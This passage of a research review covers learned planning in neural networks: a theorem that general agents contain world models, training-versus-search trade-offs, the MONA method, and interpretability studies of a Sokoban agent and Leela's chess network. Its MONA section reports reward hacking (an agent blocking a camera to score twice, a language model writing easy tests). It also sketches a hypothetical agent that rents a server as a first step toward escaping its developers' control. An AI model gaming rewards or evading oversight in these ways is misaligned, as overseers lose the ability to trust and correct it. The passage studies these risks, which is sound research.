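An agent cannot reach a wide range of goals without information about what its actions do, however it learns. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of each result of an action stays the same over time. They also assume that the agent can pursue any goal made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences, with a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If δ = 0.1, for example, the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of a perfect agent's.

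Under these conditions, a researcher can work out the probabilities of events in the agent's world from its choices alone. Suppose the researcher wants to know how often a door opens when the agent pushes it. They let the agent choose between two goals. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in 50 tries, or press a blue button and then have it open more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from blue to red as the researcher raises *k* to about 30, the door opens about 60% of the time.

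If *P* is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when *n* is 51, and 0.053 when *n* is 201. An agent that can manage longer goals must therefore have more accurate information. The bound is much less informative about rare events. When *n* is 51, the estimate for a one-in-a-thousand event could be off by more than six times its true probability. A very capable agent can still estimate unlikely outcomes poorly, which might matter a lot to an unusual plan.

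Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method in a random world with 20 states. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the world or choose partly at random, and reduced the number of goals at which an agent must succeed.

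None of this proves that a capable agent plans. An agent could simply look up its actions in a gigantic table that lists the best one for every goal and every history. A researcher could recover the world's probabilities by consulting the table, so the agent would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, but it would only be looking up answers. Richens and colleagues note that they proved the agent contains the information, not that it uses it to plan. The term *world model* is also loose. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even a policy that only outputs actions can count as implicitly containing one.

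No real network could store such a table, however. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with *n*, so a network of limited size that handled most of them would probably have to compute many of its answers as it needed them. This is Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument again. The need for compression makes planning more likely in very general agents, but this argument is not part of the proof.

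### The price of thinking at runtime

Even an agent that can plan may do better to rely on habit, because planning uses computation each time the agent does it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and varied how much they searched when they played. Each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent reach the same strength with about 15 times less computation at runtime, until it no longer searched at all.

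This surprised Jones, who had expected the same amount of computation to achieve much more at runtime than in training. On reflection, he thought the main difference was that a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve the policy for every position that might arise.

Whether extra training or extra search takes less computation therefore depends on how often people will use the policy. Suppose that training takes as much computation as a million moves made with little search, and that the developer wants a stronger player. They can train for ten times as long, which takes another nine million moves' worth of computation, or let the agent use 15 times as much computation on every move. The extra training takes less computation overall if the agent makes more than about 640,000 moves. A popular product would reach that number quickly, so developers have good reason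 to train policies to do common tasks with less search. For a hard problem that comes up once, search takes much less computation than extra training.

Jones measured the trade-off between training and planning for a hand-written search that had the exact rules of the game, and the trade-off might be very different for a learned planner. His agents also played the same game they had trained on, and more training is a weaker substitute for planning when the situation is unlike anything in the training data.

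In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained an agent to make this choice for itself in navigation and motion-planning tasks. The agent scored its reactive policy's uncertainty and planned when that policy looked unreliable. As the reactive policy improved, the agent planned less, much as Adams's rats did after long practice. If a large model learned to choose in a similar way, it might act from habit in familiar safety tests and plan mainly in situations the tests had missed.

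Developers can make learned search more or less likely through their choice of network and tasks. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to encourage it, because memory gives a network more time and somewhere to keep intermediate results. They expect that penalizing computation time and training separate systems for narrow tasks will discourage it. These two measures are hard to combine with a general assistant that works on long projects.

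### Rewarding only the next step

Developers could also shorten the period over which training rewards an agent. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs no world model, in their sense, if all its goals depend on the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent would not be much use for long tasks unless someone else planned ahead for it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give that job to an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA strengthens it only for

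r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make that judgement without seeing what the action led to. The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way that the designers did not want.

In one experiment, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can earn the reward twice if it first blocks the camera with a box, which earns nothing by itself. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of games and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task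 in 99.9%.

The overseer in this experiment was ideal because its approval came from a policy that already behaved correctly. Heath replaced it with a classifier that had learned to tell good behaviour from cheating. His best agent never cheated either, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment. It could hardly push a box, so it had little opportunity to cheat.

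Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on a pretrained language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the model sometimes wrote such tests during training but did not learn to rely on them. So MONA can stop reinforcement learning from teaching a pretrained model this kind of scheme.

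It is much less clear that MONA would restrain a model that already had a scheme. Farquhar and colleagues say that it removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the policy will behave. They note that a model with a "character" from other training might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Suppose a pretrained agent has a plan to escape its developers' control, and the first step is to rent a server that it also needs for its job. The overseer approves, and MONA rewards the agent just as it would reward an honest one. Training would discourage the plan only if the agent took a step that looked bad to the overseer. MONA may even reward some planning, since an agent that can work out what will be useful later should win approval more easily.

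MONA can also limit an agent's performance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent would have found AlphaGo's Move 37, because the overseer would not have understood why the move was good. In early 2025, they did not recommend the method for existing systems, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

Experiments can partly determine how much a late stage of training can undo. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most of them learned to seek one object and then, in a second stage, another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it went to first.

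The agents behaved fairly consistently in these unfamiliar mazes. A single score for each object was enough to predict an agent's preference in about 90% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training often remained after the second, so the agents weren't simply pursuing their latest goal. When the two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of training could change the result considerably. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from the training history with a simple model.

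The study's agents were small image-processing networks, and it measured what they sought, not whether they planned how to get it. But developers also train language models in stages, starting with pretraining. If early preferences persist in these models too, adding MONA at the end could leave a model with the ability to plan and some of its earlier goals.

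## Planning inside a network that plays Sokoban

The most detailed studies of a planner produced by model-free training use Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Between 2019 and 2025, several teams studied the same network design, first by watching it play and later by reading and rewriting its plans.

The version studied has an open area of eight by eight squares and four boxes, which the player must push onto four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes any box in the way, but cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner therefore stays there for good, and a box pushed into a corridor can block access to everything behind it.

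The reward can encourage such mistakes. The agent earns 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point at once, even if it makes the level impossible. Memorising solutions doesn't help, because there are 900,000 training levels and the tests use new ones. An agent that could work out where a push leads before making it would have a large advantage.

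### Signs of planning in its play

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* whether an agent could learn to plan using only standard network parts. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, each with 32 memory values for every square. When a layer updates a square, it draws mainly on the values for that square and its immediate neighbours. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move. It has about 1.29 million weights, no search procedure, and no component trained to predict the next board.

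Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with other networks on new levels. Some of the others had a structure that imitates a planning algorithm:

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep image-processing network | None | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler image-processing network | None | 25% | 92% |
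| I2A | Simulated futures | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Repeated value updates across a map | 12% | 56% |

The DRC beat every network with a built-in planner, although one of these, I2A, had a reported score of 90% under somewhat different training. The two image-processing networks also beat them all, despite having neither a planning structure nor a memory. A high score is therefore weak evidence of planning, as it was for Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks.

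The DRC's ability to handle unfamiliar levels is more telling. When it was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with 34% for I2A in the same test.

Guez and colleagues also held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During these *thinking steps*, the board and the network's weights stay the same, and only the memory changes. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. Garfinkel proposed this test for AlphaGo, and the DRC passes it without any search code.

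Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and measured a similar gain, 4.7% from six thinking steps. They found that the extra time helped mostly by preventing greedy pushes that ruined the level. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it would otherwise have put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

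The agent also gives itself extra time to plan. It has no "wait" action, but it sometimes walks in a loop back to where it started without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Forcing the agent to think for six steps before moving removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers instead held the agent still for as long as a loop would have taken, it then made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

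The researchers then trained new agents that could wait for a slightly smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced much of their walking in loops with waiting, but spent about the same total time on the two. A few loops may be accidents, but most seem to give the agent more computation before a risky push. Model-free training taught the agent to give up a little reward for more computation, though nobody designed it to, so a developer cannot assume that a policy's test-time compute is fixed just because the code contains no setting for it.

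### Reading the plan

None of this behaviour proves that the agent plans, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans in the memory of a DRC that they had trained for 250 million steps. They guessed that it would plan square by square, and they tested for two pieces of information:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, if it ever does

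Both are facts about the future, so the researchers can fill in the correct answers only after the game has ended. For example, if the next box to leave a square goes left, the correct answer for that square is "left".

Bush and colleagues' smallest probes each took only the 32 memory values for one square in one layer as input. The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe that always output "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. For a label such as "left", the score is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with that label and is usually right when it outputs "left".

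For box pushes, probes on the second layer's memory scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on each of the four directions. Baseline probes, which were given the board's contents at the same square, scored 0.31 for "right" and zero for the other three directions. When both kinds of probe were also given the eight surrounding squares, the baselines rose to about 0.4 and the memory probes to about 0.93. The network evidently computes information that is hard to infer from the nearby board and stores it at the square it concerns.

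The agent's plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Bush and colleagues also tested for such a list by training probes to predict the agent's action a certain number of steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the smallest probes but did only slightly better than their baselines.

On the hardest standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could use the arrows to predict box pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

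### How a plan grows, and how the agent drops a bad route

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every internal step to watch plans form. Some arrows extend square by square from a box towards a target, while others extend back from a target towards a box, until the two routes meet. Programmers call this *bidirectional search*, and it suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. The network can also extend several routes in one internal step, because it updates every square at once.

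On one board, the arrows at first led the upper-left box down into a corridor and along it to the central target. This was the shortest route, but the box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could never have got to the box's left side to push it right, or reached another box and target in the lower left. Over the next few internal steps, a longer route around the corridor replaced those arrows. On another board, two boxes had arrows to the same target, the only one the upper box could reach. The network soon rerouted the lower box.

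Bush and colleagues also changed boards mid-game. When they put a new wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes switched to the new route and sometimes kept the old one, perhaps because it stops searching once a route is complete. When they removed the agent from the board, the network's plan still connected boxes to targets, although in some cases the whole plan later vanished.

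The researchers picked these hand-made boards as illustrations, so the boards show what the network can do but not how often it does it. A more systematic test used boards where the agent starts beside a box at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The agent can push the first box straight onto a target, but that seals the corridor. There were 80 boards for each corridor length. The agent solved at least half of the boards with no extra thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long. It needed two thinking steps to solve at least half when the corridor was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen.

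The delay alone does not show that the network was planning, because any network that passes information between neighbouring squares would take longer in a longer corridor. But the probes also showed a planned path for the agent growing back from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the arrow that would have pushed the first box onto the target changed direction.

### Making the agent follow a different plan

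To test whether the plan influences the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built 200 boards with a short and a long path to the area with the boxes, and 200 more on which one box could take a short or a long route to its target. Left alone, the agent took the short way. The researchers then edited its memory with the simple rule

g′ = g + wₖ

where *g* is now the memory at one square and *wₖ* is, as before, a probe's weights for the answer *k*. They added the weights for "never" to squares along the short way, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long way.

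The agent then walked the long path on 90% to 99% of boards, depending on the layer edited, and pushed the box along the long route on 56% to 81%. Edits of a similar size with random weights worked on about 30% of boards for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for the box. The probes also showed that the edits had changed the rest of the plan, not just the next step.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 corridor boards that the agent always failed without thinking time. When they added an arrow that led the agent into the corridor, or one that moved the first box out of the way, the agent solved boards without the extra time it would otherwise have needed.

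Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, with about 24,000 cases from ordinary difficult levels. Editing the arrow for a box made the agent push it in the chosen direction 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the chosen push would have left the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck, the figure rose to 82.5%. Editing the arrows for the agent's own steps worked in only 7% of cases by the first measure and 21% by the second. The agent's own path seems to follow from its plan for the boxes.

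When the researchers forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. This is evidence that the plan is part of a working process. But it also means that anyone who hoped to control a planner by correcting its plans would have to keep correcting them for as long as the process that produced them stayed the same.

### When planning appears in training

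Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The arrows became readable early in this period. Copies with more accurate arrows also gained more from five thinking steps, as we would expect if the agent uses the arrows to plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained an agent for 2 billion steps, and it learned to plan early, before it was an expert player. By 70 million steps it had gained most of its benefit from extra thinking time, but the share of medium levels it solved kept rising, from 48% at 100 million steps to 77% at the end. On hard levels the benefit of extra time grew a little more and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. The researchers speculate that the agent had learned better rules for when to stop and think.

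### The circuit behind the arrows

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in the weights of the agent from the 2024 study. The agent's three layers have 96 *channels* in total, each of which is a map of the board with one value per square. In 20 of them, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box from there in one particular direction. Ten do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the *path channels*.

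To check that the path channels hold the plan, researchers erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 11%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41%, so the difference isn't only because there are more path channels.

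Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier push is over, then moves it to a short-term channel.

The routes grow through *plan extension kernels*. A kernel is a small grid of weights that tells the network how a square's neighbours affect it. Take a row of squares numbered from left to right, and let r(x) be the strength of "push right" on square *x*. Leaving out most of the detail, each update looks like this:

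r(x) ← a · r(x − 1) + b · r(x + 1) + s(x)

The term with *a* extends a route forwards, because a box pushed right from one square arrives at the next. The term with *b* extends it backwards from a target. The last term, s(x), depends on the board. It can start a route near a box or a target, and it is negative at a wall. The kernels encode where a push will move a box, which is part of a world model, although no one trained the network to predict this.

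The same kernels can remove a route. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5, every r starts at zero, square 1 has a box with s = 1, and square 4 has a wall with s = −3. After two updates, the value on square 2 rises to 0.5 as the route spreads from the box. After the third update, it drops to −0.25 because the negative value from the wall has reached it from the other side.

Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes tend to go straight when they can. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. This competition developed within the first 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

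### One board from first plan to revised plan

Taufeeque and colleagues followed all these parts at work on a 20 by 20 board, four times the area of the boards used in training. The network's final layers fit only one board size, so they had to replace those layers with a small probe that reads off the next move.

1. One route starts to grow forwards from the box and another backwards from the target.
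2. The route from the target comes to a junction, where it can continue upwards or turn left. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so it continues upwards. (The route runs backwards, so the box would come down this stretch.)
3. The route meets a wall and turns. It carries on through squares from which the agent would push the box to the right, until it meets another wall and can go no further.
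4. The wall at this dead end produces a strong negative value in the "push right" channel. The kernels pass it back along the route, which weakens "push down" at the junction.
5. "Push right" now wins at the junction. The route turns left there and eventually joins the one that has been growing from the box.

To check the fourth step, the researchers changed the negative values near the dead end into positive ones. The network no longer backed out, and its plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned push had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the push in 85% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

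The network drops routes that lead nowhere, but it does not seem to measure how good a route is. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partial routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When they started the longer route three squares short and kept the other at two, it chose the shorter one. The choice depends on how soon and how strongly a route connects. In normal play this favours short routes, because they take fewer updates to complete.

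The training reward penalised the agent for every step, so it favoured short routes. The network learned a stand-in for this preference, which gives the same result in ordinary play but a different one in a situation the researchers set up. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference harmless, which it is in a box-pushing game. They also describe the agent as a real example of the learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted, with an objective slightly different from the one it was trained on.

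### How much one small network can show

There is strong evidence for two of the three conditions in Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, that the agent forms plans and that the plans influence what it does. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and did not find one, and they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing whole plans. The circuit they found a year later suggests a limited form of evaluation. Rival routes exist side by side for a while, but they compete square by square, and the network mainly tests whether a route can be completed. That is enough to reject a plan that would fail, but it is much less than AlphaZero's search does when it estimates who will win from each position.

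The agent's world is also unusually convenient for planning. The agent can see the whole board, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and each push affects only neighbouring squares. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, so it can represent a route across the board as a path through the matching positions in memory. An agent that works for a company has no such map, and it cannot observe much of what decides whether its plan succeeds, including what other people know and intend.

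Some results extend beyond the one network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more DRCs that they trained from different random starting weights. Bush and colleagues have preliminary evidence of similar plans in DRCs with other numbers of layers and internal steps, in a ResNet with no memory, and in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man. The ResNet appears to refine its plan from layer to layer. All of these networks are small and play on grids. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less orderly environment.

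Taufeeque and colleagues used knowledge of the circuit to help the network solve larger mazes. The original network failed zigzag mazes of 16 by 16 squares or more because its routes faded before they could connect. After the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, with no further training, the network solved such mazes up to 25 by 25. With a larger increase, the plans could become stuck or chaotic.

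Even so, the reconstruction is incomplete. The researchers could not work out what 21 of the 96 channels do. They cannot explain how the agent decides to leave a box, work on another and return to the first, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes which plan it picks, with no apparent benefit. These gaps remain after years of work on a network with 1.29 million weights, a playing field of 64 squares and only four possible moves.

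## Look-ahead in a chess network, and why it does not always decide the move

Changing the Sokoban agent's plan often changed its next move. Researchers have also found look-ahead in a much larger chess network, but it sometimes finds a winning line and then plays a different move.

The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Like AlphaZero, Leela combines a network that suggests moves with a tree search that examines them. The version researchers have studied most has 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights, almost 80 times as many as the Sokoban agent.

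Leela's developers trained this network to imitate searches guided by an earlier Leela network. If a search made 600 of its 800 visits to one move and 200 to another, the target for that position was 75% for the first move and 25% for the second. They trained a second output, the *value head*, to predict whether the player to move would win, draw or lose.

With the search switched off, the network passes a position through its layers once and outputs a probability for each legal move, so any look-ahead must happen inside the layers. The network still plays well. A bot that uses a slightly smaller network of this kind without search has reached ratings above 2,600 on Lichess.

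The design also makes the network easier to study, because it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which move information between squares. Each head calculates 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that set how much information moves from one square to the other.

### Three signs of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, focused on positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a much smaller Leela network did not.

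In one position, White's knight moves to g6 with check, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter when it chooses the knight move.

To test this, they used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different board, for example with one pawn removed, on which the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that made little difference to the small network's output, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly give the same answer on both boards. They then ran the full network on the original board and replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered board.

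They measured the effect in *log odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched every other square except the altered one and the one where the first move lands. Patching the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

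The second line of evidence is an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, such as from h4 to g6. Setting the single attention weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Jenner and colleagues blocked only the heads for the piece that would be standing on the third move's square from passing on information from that square. In longer puzzles, which continued after the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

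The third line of evidence comes from a probe trained to predict where the third move would land, given the square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. However, they come from a selected set of puzzles. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square where the first move landed, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were generally weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

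### Alternative lines and longer ones

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for such a comparison in puzzles where the same network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The network also had to assign a high probability to each line's continuation, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified.

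Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the *other* line. This is some evidence that the network compares lines, so that its choice between two moves depends partly on where each one leads. But the effects were fairly small, and in many of the puzzles the network already noticeably favoured one line.

Cruz also tested look-ahead of up to seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The effect for the seventh was small, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, so seven moves is probably close to the limit. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also does so from the fifth and, weakly, from the seventh. The network therefore seems to use a general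 mechanism instead of a separate rule for each distance.

How the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position. That head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. Probes can also read the opponent's future moves, but patching the squares of those moves has little direct effect. Cruz acknowledges that these methods cannot determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain much of how the Sokoban agent plans, but neither chess study explains how Leela's network finds its future moves.

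### Winning moves that disappear

Jenner and colleagues excluded the puzzles that the network got wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied some of those failures by working out which move each layer would have chosen.

They adapted a technique called the *logit lens*. To read layer 8, for example, they ran the network normally through that layer, set the later layers' contributions to zero, and fed the result into the usual output stage. They kept the later layers' rescaling steps so that the activations would reach the output stage in roughly their usual form. The method involves no extra training, which is useful because a decoder trained to reproduce the network's final answer would tend to hide any disagreement between that answer and the middle layers.

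The output stage does not normally read middle layers, so Sandmann and colleagues checked that the results made sense by having the layers play each other. The layers are numbered 0 to 14. Moves read from layer 11 earned a rating of 1,117, those from layer 13 earned 1,670, and the full network earned 2,268. The late layers therefore greatly improve the network's play overall.

But later layers also lose some winning moves. The full network failed to solve 1,140 of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues' figures imply that about 450 of these had each been solved by at least one earlier layer. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles* and found them in four other Leela networks too.

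To study them, they returned to the full Lichess collection and applied the filters from the 2024 study, but this time they kept puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the winning move and the final output did not. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier moves had been played, which showed that it could find the rest of the solution. This left 8,648 positions. By comparison, 23,601 puzzles that the network solved passed the original filters.

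In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. The winning first move is usually a capture, a check or both, but in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate.

There is a dull explanation for some of this. The early layers like captures and checks in general, so they may pick a winning sacrifice by luck, and the later layers may simply be correcting a crude habit. To find out, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles:

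- Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers.
- Cutting the single attention weight from the third move's square to the first lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, it had more effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together.
- Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved.

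The causal effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the winning move had a lower final probability. A more convincing test used puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the winning move was still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting that one attention weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. Look-ahead was evidently decisive in many of these cases, and luck cannot explain them. In the other puzzles, the network may have used different pathways, or a bias toward captures may have been enough to keep the move in first place.

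### One position, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The table shows the probability of four moves as Sandmann and colleagues read them from different layers:

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 66.5% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
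| Queen takes on h2 | 23.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The winning move, a capture on f1, is the network's top choice from layer 0, which is far too early for much look-ahead to be the reason. At that stage the network favours several queen captures, and this is one of them. In layer 12, the move's probability jumps to 88.3%, while that of the capture on h2, which also gives check but loses, falls almost to zero. The network separates these similar-looking moves in the same layer as the head that carries information back from the third move. Cutting that head's key weight reduces the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead still supports the move in the final output.

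Then the last two layers change the network's choice to queen to c8, a losing retreat that almost no earlier layer gave any weight.

The network can identify the right move by evaluating the positions that result. Its value head predicts a win with 99.8% probability after the capture on f1 and a loss with 98.9% probability after the retreat. Across all the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's own choice 97.0% of the time. Trying both moves and comparing the ratings would correct nearly all the mistakes.

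Some reversals are less serious. In another puzzle, the probability of a rook sacrifice that wins material falls from 88.0% in layer 10 to 12.1% in the final output. The network gives a higher probability to another rook move, after which Stockfish rates the position as almost exactly level.

### A preference for safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move was still ranked first after the last layer's attention step. The one remaining step in that layer processes each square separately, so it could not have gathered new information from other squares. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were applying a general preference for safe moves.

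They measured such preferences with concepts from an old version of Stockfish, which rates a position for things like the safety of each king and the threats that each side faces. For a concept *c*, a layer's preference is

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, *s* is the current position, and *s′* is the position after the move. The sum covers all legal moves. Suppose an attacking move lowers the safety of the player's own king by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them 80% and 20% has a preference of −30. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, its preference is 0, so it puts more weight on king safety.

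Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift caused the mistakes, the researchers steered the network. Using positions from ordinary games, they calculated which change to the activations would make the final output give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction at layer 13, and the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. They also tried pushes in random directions on the general set of puzzles, and these had much less effect.

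This is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but the 71.7% probably overstates how often steering recovered a solution that the network had already found. In the general set, the same steering also led the network to solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering made the network play more boldly, which often helps in puzzles because the answer tends to be a sacrifice. The network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues present the steering as a proof of concept. They have not worked out how the network implements the preference, and they ran their causal tests on only one network.

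To test whether Leela had learned to avoid these sacrifices from the search it was trained to imitate, the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. It devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the winning move, but the network had most likely never seen them. It seems to have learned a preference that is sensible in ordinary games and applied it to positions where it was wrong.

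### What a developer can infer from a plan

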